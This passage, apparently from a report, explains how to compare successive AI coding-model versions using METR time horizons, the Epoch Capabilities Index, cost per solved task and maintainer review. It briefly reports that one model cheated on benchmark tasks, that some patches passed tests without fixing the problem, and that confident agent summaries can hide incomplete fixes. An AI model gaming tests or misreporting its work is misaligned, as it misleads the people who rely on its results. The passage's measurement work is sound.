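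A longer horizon can therefore come either from solving tasks that the old version always failed or from succeeding more often on tasks it sometimes solved. METR publishes its raw data, so readers can count the tasks that went from no successes in six runs to several, though a few of these changes will be due to luck.

### Estimates beyond the longest tasks

METR (2026) revised its task suite in January. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, and METR changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new suite and found that the longest horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a slower pace of a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 through 2025.

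The trend in task length is clearer than the estimate for any one model. In November 2025, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, the top about five times the bottom. By March 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, the top more than 12 times the bottom. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks, the times humans need for those tasks are more often guesses, and the best models have nearly saturated the suite.

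Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. If horizons double every 131 days, Opus 4.6 should have had a horizon of about 7.5 hours. Its interval includes both 7.5 hours, which would be ordinary progress, and 50 hours, which would be a tenfold increase in one version. The measurement supports an improvement but leaves its size very uncertain.

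In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If a model solved three of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could be between about 15% and 95%, and repeated runs would narrow that range only a little.

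Cheating makes time horizons harder to measure. In June, METR tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Accepting such runs can add some points to an ordinary benchmark score, as in Cursor's reruns, but here, counting them as successes rather than failures multiplied the horizon by about 24, because a few extra successes on long tasks shift the curve a lot near the top of the scale.

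METR also doesn't measure every release. Its list of recent models without a time horizon has included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so time horizons could not show how much either model improved on its predecessor.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a further METR update, published on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Longer tasks are the right remedy for the 16-hour limit, but four attempts at a 40-hour task take a month of one professional's time, and some may fail.

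### How well human time measures difficulty

Using task length to measure difficulty assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. Long tasks require many steps in a row, and models seemed to fail more often at stringing steps together than at any single step.

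Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this for the suite as a whole, but found that difficulty hardly rises across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. They let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on the logarithmic scale. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore made a much smaller advance than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both horizons grew tenfold.

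The flat stretch, where all tasks are about equally hard, no longer affects the 50% horizons of leading models, which are far above it. It does affect 80% horizons of 20 to 25 minutes, like those of o3 and GPT-5, because a slight improvement in ability is enough to move a horizon through it. Nobody knows whether there is another such stretch among tasks longer than the current ones. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship between length and difficulty stays close to a straight line there.

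The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that METR treats each task's time as exactly known, although it may rest on a few attempts or a guess. Including that uncertainty widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%. METR also averages only the successful attempts, which can make a task look easier than it is. If two engineers finished a task in three hours and two others gave up after six, METR would record three hours. Taking failures into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

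Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. An error that scales all human times equally changes the horizons of the old and new versions by the same factor. If the true horizons of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were 2.3 times the published 5 and 12 hours, they would be 11.5 and 27.6 hours, and the newer model's would still be 2.4 times as long. The ratio between two versions is therefore safer to use than the hours. But an error that grows with task length would distort the ratio too, and could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

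The hours are also misleading if a manager reads them as staff time. METR's contractors start each task with little or no background, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the codebase might need much less time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily do 12 hours of a senior engineer's usual work.

The tasks are also cleaner than most work because each is self-contained, with a clear specification and a result that a program can score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The November update tests judgement more directly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical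 arguments.

Neither of those is a coding task, but software engineering also involves judgement, such as deciding what to build or which of two designs will be easier to maintain. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which may be why Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics. A new version's horizon could grow quickly on automatically scored tasks while its design decisions improve much more slowly.

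### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, needs no human times. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI estimates how hard the benchmarks are by comparing the scores of models that took more than one of them. In essence, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $k_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to all the known scores. The time horizon uses the same kind of mathematics, which psychologists developed for educational tests, but it bases difficulty on how long tasks take people.

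An invented example shows how this lets us compare models that have no test in common. An easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. Model X has taken only the easy benchmark and scored 95%, while model Z has taken only the hard one and scored 50%. Their scores alone don't show which is better. But model Y has taken both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one.

In log-odds, Y scores about +2 on the easy benchmark and −2 on the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 4 units harder. X's 95% on the easy benchmark puts it 2.9 units above that benchmark's difficulty. Z's 50% on the hard benchmark puts it level with that benchmark, 4 units above the easy one. Z is therefore about one unit ahead of X, despite its much lower score.

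Many models on the real index are in Y's position. GPT-5 mini, for example, solved 78% of a set of competition mathematics problems but only 19% of FrontierMath, a much harder set. Its ECI at that effort setting is 142.0. GPT-5 nano, with an ECI of 138.8, solved 8% of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 mini therefore scored about three points higher on the index and solved more than twice as many FrontierMath problems.

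The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. In theory, a ten-point gain means the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that any existing measure has this property, because a small change in a benchmark score can reflect a large change in capability, or the reverse. The flat stretch in METR's data is an example of this problem, and the ECI has no outside measure that would reveal a similar problem.

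When the ECI came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or about once every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure of 131 days. The close match is partly expected, because the 5-point figure itself comes from comparing the index with METR's horizons, but the two methods do give a similar picture of the overall pace.

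### Higher overall, lower on software engineering

GPT-6 Astra's results illustrate why a general index is a poor guide to coding. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks them down by subject:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General ECI | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering (SWE-ECI) | 164 | 167 |

Epoch AI calculates the subject scores from subsets of the same benchmarks and puts them on the same scale. Astra's SWE-ECI of 164 means it does as well on software benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 164. Its mathematics score of 170 set a record and helped lift its general score above Fable 5.1's.

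Differences of this kind often persist from one version to the next. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Anthropic's models scored higher on software engineering than their general ECI would suggest. A buyer who compared companies by their models' general ECI would tend to underrate Anthropic's models for coding.

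The general index can also mislead in comparisons of successive versions. GPT-6 Astra's general ECI is 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's 162. If most of that gain came from mathematics, Astra's software score could have risen much less, or not at all. The better comparison for software would be between their SWE-ECI scores.

A general index can also miss an improvement in software work. The new GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index in September, but on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 59% and Sol 40%. Artificial Analysis also placed Astra 5 points below Fable 5.1 overall, while the ECI places it 2 points above. The two indexes use different tests, and a model's rank depends partly on which tests are included. Both put Fable 5.1 ahead on software engineering, by 70 to 67 on Artificial Analysis' coding index, although Astra beats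 it by 7 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Gaps of two or three points may not be real. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 145.3 to 148.5 for o3 and 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A subject score is likely to be even less certain, because it can rest on as few as two benchmarks. But overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, because two models tested on the same benchmarks share some of the error. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the index that compares models directly, which is a better basis for judging a small gap.

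### What an index inherits from its tests

If a benchmark's scores are contaminated, any index that combines them is too. In the invented case above, suppose model Y had seen some of the easy benchmark's answers in training and would have scored 73% without them, not 88%. The hard benchmark would then be only 3 units harder than the easy one, and Z's lead over X would vanish. Y's contaminated score would have created that lead, even though neither X nor Z had seen any answers.

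With 41 benchmarks and many models, a single bad score matters far less, but a company that trains towards several popular tests can still raise its model's ECI. Epoch AI acknowledges this and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. It runs some of the tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which guards against companies reporting only their best scores, but not against a model having learned the answers in training.

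Saturated tests also cause a technical problem. The formula reaches a score of 100% only at infinite ability, so anyone fitting it has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. A replacement of 99% corresponds to log-odds of 4.6 and one of 99.9% to 6.9, and Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new index depends on the choice. The problem will grow as models saturate more benchmarks. The newest models have nearly saturated the repaired SWE-Bench Pro.

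Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November with an ECI of 174. That is 10 points above the score Lee gives for Fable 5.1, or more than eight months of progress at the usual rate. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive and changed its method in November, so the true gap may be a little different. But a gain this large is unlikely to be noise, and it is good evidence that Fable 5.2 is more capable across many kinds of test. Its SWE-ECI is needed to tell how much of the gain is in software engineering. A high ECI also does not guarantee useful work, since the two models with the highest ECIs were among those that fell short in Hong's trial.

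## Price, speed and effort compared at equal success

Neither the time horizon nor the ECI accounts for what a result costs. Launch announcements make it easy to confuse savings with gains in ability, because they quote prices per token and often give each model's score only at its best-scoring effort setting.

### From price per token to cost per solved task

A coding agent works in many short steps, and at each step it sends the model the whole conversation so far. Providers charge much less for text they have already processed (cached input), so the bill for a long session can depend more on the cached price than on the advertised one. Here is an invented attempt at the prices that Artificial Analysis gives for GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, leaving out any charge for storing text in the cache:

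| Tokens used in one attempt | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million cached input | $5.00 | $2.00 |
| 100,000 new input | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| 40,000 output | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| Total | $8.00 | $4.40 |

The advertised prices fell by 20%, but this attempt costs 45% less. Caching can fail, and if the provider had to process half of the repeated text again at full price, the GPT-6.2 Astra attempt would cost $23.40. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* reports that cache hit rates vary with how a provider routes requests, which can change the effective cost considerably.

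Token use also changes between versions. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) report in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* that Claude Opus 4.7 splits text into tokens in a new way that can raise token use by up to 35%, which they regard as a hidden price increase. By contrast, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.1 Sol cost 31% less per task than GPT-6 Sol on the general index, even though its advertised prices were the same and it wrote more output tokens. The saving must have come from input, where the price of cached text had halved.

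Cost per solved task takes all of this into account, along with the money spent on failures. It is total spending on attempts divided by the number of tasks solved. With one attempt per task, that is

$$\text{cost per solved task} = \frac{C}{p}$$

where $C$ is the average cost of an attempt and $p$ is the success rate. At $4 an attempt and 40% success, ten attempts cost $40 and solve four tasks, or $10 each. Halving the price brings this down to $5, but the model still solves only four tasks in ten.

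*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to single problems. If a model has no chance of solving a problem, the cost per solution is infinite, and cutting the price doesn't change that. An average over many tasks can hide this. In the invented 100-task test, versions A and B each solve 72 tasks, so at $4 an attempt both cost $5.56 per solved task. On the ten hard tasks, B costs $6.67 per solved task, while A costs $40 in total and solves none.

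The formula also leaves out the cost of having people check the work, as do Artificial Analysis' cost figures. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 an attempt and succeeds 25% of the time, while an expensive one costs $6 and succeeds 75% of the time. Counting only model spending, the cheap model costs $4 per solved task and the expensive one $8. If an engineer also spends $10 worth of time checking each attempt, the figures become $44 and about $21. The expensive model costs less per solved task whenever checking costs more than $1.50 an attempt.

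### Score-against-cost curves

Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a maintainer would accept a change. Cognition plots each model's score against its average cost per attempt, including failed ones, at list prices with public discounts applied. The models worth considering are those on the Pareto frontier, where no other model scores at least as well for less money. Claude Opus 5.5 is at the expensive end of the frontier, and Luna, Haiku and Sol are at the cheap end. Cognition singles out GPT-6.1 Sol as particularly strong for its cost.

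A buyer can choose a model today from a single point for each one, but needs a curve for each model, with a point for each effort setting, to see what kind of improvement an upgrade brings. Critical Insights describes such curves on an earlier FrontierCode chart. The chart's cost axis is logarithmic, so the step from $1 to $2 looks as wide as the step from $10 to $20.

Here is an invented old version with three possible successors. A dash means that a version has no setting at that cost.

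| Average cost per attempt | Old version | Cheaper successor | Stronger successor | Longer-running successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30% | 40% | 38% | 30% |
| $2 | 40% | 46% | 48% | 40% |
| $4 | 46% | 50% | 55% | 46% |
| $8 | 50% | – | 60% | 50% |
| $16 | – | – | – | 54% |

At $2 an attempt, the cheaper successor beats the old version by 6 points and the stronger one by 8, so a test at that budget alone would barely distinguish them. The gap is wider at the top of their curves, where the cheaper successor levels off at 50% and the stronger one reaches 60%. The old version also peaks at 50%, but at twice the cost of the cheaper successor.

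The longer-running successor could also set a record score, but it scores the same as the old version at every cost both reach and gains its extra four points by spending $16. A team could spend the same $16 on two attempts with the old version.

To draw such curves, an evaluator runs both versions on the same tasks in the same harness, several times at each effort setting, and records the cost of every attempt. If the new version had improved on hard tasks, it would solve some that the old version failed at every setting.

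Published scores often cover only a model's best effort setting. On the original FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every effort setting and reported the best setting's average. OpenAI's launch scores for GPT-6 Astra were also the highest at any effort setting. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results inflates the score slightly. If five settings were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 2 points, the best of the five would be about 2.3 points too high on average.

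The most expensive setting doesn't always give the best results. On the Coding Agent Index, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3 points higher at xhigh than at max. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.1 Sol at xhigh scored 6 points higher than GPT-6 Sol at max, but with both models at max, the gain was only 3 points. GPT-6 Sol might also have done better at xhigh. SitePoint reports that Claude Opus 5 got its best FrontierCode 1.1 scores at medium effort.

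### What the effort settings show in Cursor's rerun

Cursor's rerun of SWE-bench Multilingual is one of the few published comparisons of successive versions at several effort settings. These are the scores that Jain gives for the strict harness, which blocks access to the published fixes:

| Effort setting | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | – | 72.6% | 74.4% | – | – |
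| Medium | – | 75.7% | 77.8% | – | 74.2% |
| High | 75.2% | 77.8% | 79.3% | 73.3% | 74.7% |
| Xhigh | – | 78.6% | 80.7% | 75.2% | 74.4% |
| Max | 76.1% | 80.5% | 82.0% | – | – |

Opus 4.8 at medium effort matches the score of Opus 4.7 at high, and at xhigh it matches Opus 4.7 at max. Opus 4.8 scores only slightly higher at max than at xhigh. If each effort level cost the same in both versions, a user could lower the effort by one level and keep the old score.

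The table doesn't include costs, so it can't show whether lowering the effort setting would save money. Settings with the same name can differ in cost, as Willison's pelican drawings showed. GPT-5.5 at medium effort scores within a point of GPT-5.4 at xhigh, but Kan, Nanos and Kruse report that GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token, so it would have to use less than half as many tokens to be cheaper.

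GPT-5.5's score also barely changes from medium to xhigh effort, so the extra reasoning seems not to have helped on these tasks. Even where more effort helps, it can be slow. On its general index, Artificial Analysis measured 3.6 minutes and $1.42 per task for GPT-6 Astra at low effort, against 22.2 minutes and $6.24 at max. It also found that going from xhigh to max raised the score from 55 to 57 and roughly doubled the time.

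### When retries help

Another way to spend more is to try again. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With a 20% chance per attempt, three attempts give $1-0.8^3$, or 48.8%. At 0%, the result is zero however many attempts anyone pays for.

The team also needs a way to recognise a correct patch. If it has a reliable test for the bug, it can run that test on all three patches. Otherwise it has to pick one, and a random choice is still right only 20% of the time.

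An imperfect test is most dangerous on hard problems. Suppose a test accepts every correct patch and 10% of wrong ones. If 20% of a model's patches are correct, then 71% of those that pass are correct. If only 2% are correct, then only 17% of those that pass are correct, so a team that keeps retrying until a patch passes will usually end up with a wrong fix.

The attempts also have to be independent, and often they aren't. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would have solved about 96%. Sol must therefore have had little or no chance on many of the tasks, and more retries would have added few successes.

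GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the same tasks in one attempt. So on at least 19% of the tasks, Astra succeeded in one attempt and Sol failed in all four. This is unusually good evidence that Astra solves harder tasks, because Sol had more attempts. OpenAI doesn't give the cost of these attempts, but Sol's four cost more in total unless an Astra attempt costs at least four times as much as a Sol attempt. The result comes from OpenAI's own tests, though, and reverse engineering is a narrow part of software work.

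Retries can favour a cheaper model when both models have some chance of success. A June 2026 copy of the DeepSWE leaderboard in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026) gives these results:

| | Claude Fable 5 (max) | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 70% ± 4 | 67% ± 6 |
| Average cost per attempt | $21.63 | $7.23 |
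| Cost per solved task | $30.90 | $10.79 |

Three GPT-5.5 attempts cost almost exactly as much as one Fable 5 attempt. If a team can recognise a correct patch, GPT-5.5 only has to solve a few more tasks on its second or third try to beat Fable 5 for about the same money. Allowing retries can change a ranking. In one month's results on the SWE-rebench benchmark, Kimi K2 Thinking was the best open model on one attempt, but the small Qwen3-Coder-Next was the best within five attempts.

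On FrontierCode's hardest set, GPT-5.5 used as little as a quarter of the tokens that Claude Opus 4.8 used, but it scored 6.3%, compared with 13.4% for Opus. GPT-5.5 may be better value per point, but a lower price doesn't help a team whose problem only Opus can solve.

Erol and colleagues found that which of two models was cheaper depended on the task. They calculated the expected cost of solving a problem when a human expert takes over wherever that is cheaper. For adding two-digit numbers, GPT-4o mini was about 20 times cheaper than the reasoning model o3-mini. For competition mathematics, using GPT-4o mini cost $14.67 a problem, against $2.03 for o3-mini, because the expert had to do much more of the work.

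### Time and cost from one version to the next

Early 2026 results on SCBench show how much two model upgrades can differ. The benchmark has 20 programming problems split into 93 checkpoints, each of which adds requirements to the agent's earlier code. Every model ran at a high reasoning setting with the same prompt. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | GPT-5.3 Codex | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
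|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints with core tests passed | 36.6% | 51.6% | 44.6% | 53.8% |
| Checkpoints with all their own tests passed | 14.0% | 23.7% | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Average time per checkpoint | 16.2 min | 7.5 min | 7.6 min | 14.4 min |
| Average cost per checkpoint | $3.21 | $3.14 | $2.64 | $3.47 |
| Cost per checkpoint with core tests passed | $8.77 | $6.09 | $5.92 | $6.45 |

GPT-5.3 Codex raised the share of checkpoints that passed the core tests by 15 percentage points. It also took less than half the time and cost 2% less, so higher spending can't explain the gain.

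Opus 4.6 also solved more checkpoints than Opus 4.5, but it took nearly twice as long and cost 32% more. Its cost per solved checkpoint was 9% higher, and each additional solved checkpoint cost about $9. Opus 4.5 might have closed some of the gap with a larger budget, but this is untested because the comparison used only one effort setting for each model.

Both gains are less certain than they would be with 93 independent results, because an early mistake can carry over into later checkpoints. In one problem, Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected a kind of input at the third checkpoint, and the resulting failures continued through the fifth.

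GPT-6 Astra, a more recent case, costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis found that at max effort it cost only about 15% more per coding task, because it used a third as many tokens. A third of the tokens at 2.5 times the price would cost 17% less than Sol, so Astra must have used a larger share of the more expensive tokens, such as output tokens.

Astra cost 15% more than Sol on average and scored 62 to Sol's 55 on the Coding Agent Index. If we treat these scores as success rates, both models cost about $11 per success. Most of Astra's gain came from its large lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which the extra spending is unlikely to explain. On DeepSWE, Astra scored lower than Sol, 68% to 72%. The overall lead also depends on the version of the index. At launch, as Willison noted, Artificial Analysis had measured a lead of only 2 points at about the same cost.

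Some upgrades mainly save time and money. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026) reports a programmer's own test. The programmer reads each model's project by hand, and a judge then scores it without knowing which model wrote it. GPT-5.4 scored 95 in 22 minutes for about $16, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92 in 17 minutes for the equivalent of about $8.70. Because both scores are already close to 100, the test can't show much gain on harder work.

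OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark for computer use, where a model operates programs through the screen. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The times come from simulations and the scores include partial credit, so these figures don't give a time per completed task. But Astra took about half as long, so longer running time doesn't explain its higher score.

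Customers can also pay for speed without changing the model. OpenAI's fast mode runs GPT-6 Astra up to twice as fast at twice the price. Kan, Nanos and Kruse describe a 2.5-fold speed-up for six times the price with Claude Opus 4.6, and some of their engineers were reluctant to move to Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode. Faster responses don't enable the same model to solve new problems. A fair comparison of two versions therefore has to use the same speed tier and measure time between the same start and end points. Artificial Analysis, for example, counts only the time an agent is running, not setup or grading.

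### Whether cheaper attempts make new tasks feasible

A lower price can still let a team solve problems it couldn't afford to solve before. Suppose a team will spend at most $10 on a bug, and each attempt by a model costs $8 and has a 20% chance of fixing it. The team can afford one attempt. If a successor with the same success rate costs $2 an attempt, the team can afford five, and its chance of at least one correct fix rises to 67%.

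Whether this counts as a gain on hard tasks depends on which budget is held equal. The new version solves more bugs for the same money, but not in the same number of attempts. Both comparisons are useful, but an evaluator should say which one they made. The saving could also pay for a longer run, or for a second agent to write tests and look for mistakes in the first one's patch.

How much extra spending helps depends on how it is used. Erol and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among several answers, or having a model revise its own answer, rarely justified the added cost. This may not hold for coding, because they tested much older models on questions with short answers, and a program can often check code. Still, the higher effort settings in Cursor's strict harness also brought modest gains for the Opus models and almost none for GPT-5.5.

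Cheaper models may do more to widen the range of ordinary work worth delegating. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. A team might leave a backlog of small bugs unfixed at $10 a fix but clear it at $2, even though the older model could have fixed every bug.

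## Human review of the code and of the text around it

The cost per solved task depends on what counts as solved, and in most of the comparisons so far an automated grader decided that. A person who reviews an agent's work usually gets both a code change and a written summary of it, and can judge three things separately: whether the code works, meaning that it does what the request asked and breaks nothing else; whether it is mergeable, meaning good enough for a project's maintainer to accept; and whether the summary is clear and confident. A new model version can improve on any one of these without improving on the others.

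The explanation can also affect how a reviewer judges the code. Suppose a web shop charges customers twice if they reload the payment page or press the back button. An agent fixes only the reload problem, then writes a summary that names the cause, describes the fix and lists 14 passing tests. A reviewer who reads the summary first will tend to check whether the code matches it. It does, but neither covers the back button, which a reviewer who started from the request would have tried. If the next version of the model makes the same mistake but writes a better summary, the reviewer has even less reason to look further.

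### Maintainers' verdicts on changes that pass the tests

In a study published in March 2026, METR had four maintainers review 296 changes that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks and say whether they would merge them. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one was from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one was from pytest (a testing tool). The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

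METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project on GitHub, and the maintainers reviewed it much as they would any contribution. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. METR deleted stray debugging files beforehand and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which helped the models. The project's usual automatic checks would not run on the old code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a grader built from tests.

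The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about borderline work, so METR expresses every score as a percentage of this human baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 points below the automated scores (standard error 2.7). Maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. Even when METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were only about half of their automated ones.

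METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. This may be wrong, because OpenAI's audit found that many of Verified's hardest tasks have tests that reject correct work. METR checked 31 failing changes on 27 tasks and found that the tests had wrongly rejected correct work on only one task. The sample wasn't random, but correcting for that error rate barely changes the results.

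The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would get comments and revise the change. METR therefore does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The tasks were also small, with human-written changes averaging about 17 lines, so the study doesn't show how often maintainers would accept a model's work on a large, difficult change.

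### Solving more problems or writing tidier code

METR recorded the main reason for all but a few of the rejections. Some changes did not fix the reported problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

These reasons differ between versions in ways that the merge rate doesn't capture. Maintainers accepted far more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without fixing the problem. The acceptance rate was almost the same for Opus 4 as for 3.7 Sonnet, but many changes went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models on quality.

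An invented example with 100 changes per version shows why the distinction matters:

| Maintainer's verdict | Old version | Tidier successor | Stronger successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not fix the problem | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Fixes it but breaks other code | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Works, but the code is not good enough | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| Mergeable | 20 | 35 | 20 |

The tidier successor nearly doubles the merge rate without solving any more problems. The stronger one produces 60 working changes instead of 45, but its merge rate stays at 20%. The stronger successor is the better choice for a team with an unsolved bug, since an engineer can tidy up a working fix, while the tidier one is better for a team that wants to merge routine changes with little editing.

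### Slower improvement under human review

From older to newer models, merge rates also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automated scores. The evidence for this difference is much weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. The standard error is 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +20. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The pattern held for Sphinx and pytest but not for scikit-learn.

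Even if the difference is real, it doesn't mean that newer models write less acceptable code. If an older model passes the tests on 30% of tasks and a newer one on 60%, and maintainers reject half of the passing changes from each, the merge rate rises from 15% to 30%, a gain of 15 points compared with 30 on the benchmark. In METR's sample, the number of test-passing changes rose from 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63 for Sonnet 4.5, about 15 months later. A constant rejection rate would be enough to produce a difference of roughly the size METR found.

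A blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, goes further and argues that merge rates had not improved since early 2025. It compares how well a rising line, a single step up followed by a flat line, and a flat line throughout describe METR's merge rates. It fits each to four of the five models and predicts the fifth, repeating this until each model has been left out once. The flat line had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the rising line.

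The flat line had the smallest error, but not by much. Those figures correspond to typical errors of about 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points. The test also puts the rising line at a disadvantage, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only model from 2024. When the test leaves it out, the line has to extend back several months from four models released close together. Five models are too few to show that merge rates rose or to support the post's conclusion that models' programming ability had not improved for over a year.

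Combining models from different companies in one trend may also hide some progress. METR converted the maintainers' decisions into 50% time horizons, which were 2 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5, released shortly before Sonnet 4.5, had a horizon of only 2 minutes, which lowers the later part of the trend. These estimates are rough because few of Verified's tasks are long. The automated grader gave Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 50 minutes, so changing the grader affected the horizon more than changing between these three Claude versions.

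All five models are now more than a year old. For newer models, FrontierCode's maintainer-written criteria are the closest substitute, but they don't show how often maintainers would merge those models' work on SWE-bench Verified.

### How preference votes become ratings

Maintainers' time is expensive, so many published human judgements of models come from volunteers. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with a formula like the one used for chess players:

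$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two models' ratings, chosen to best fit all the votes. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a model with a 70-point lead should win about 60% of the time. The rating measures how often people prefer a model's answers, which may have little to do with how many problems it solves.

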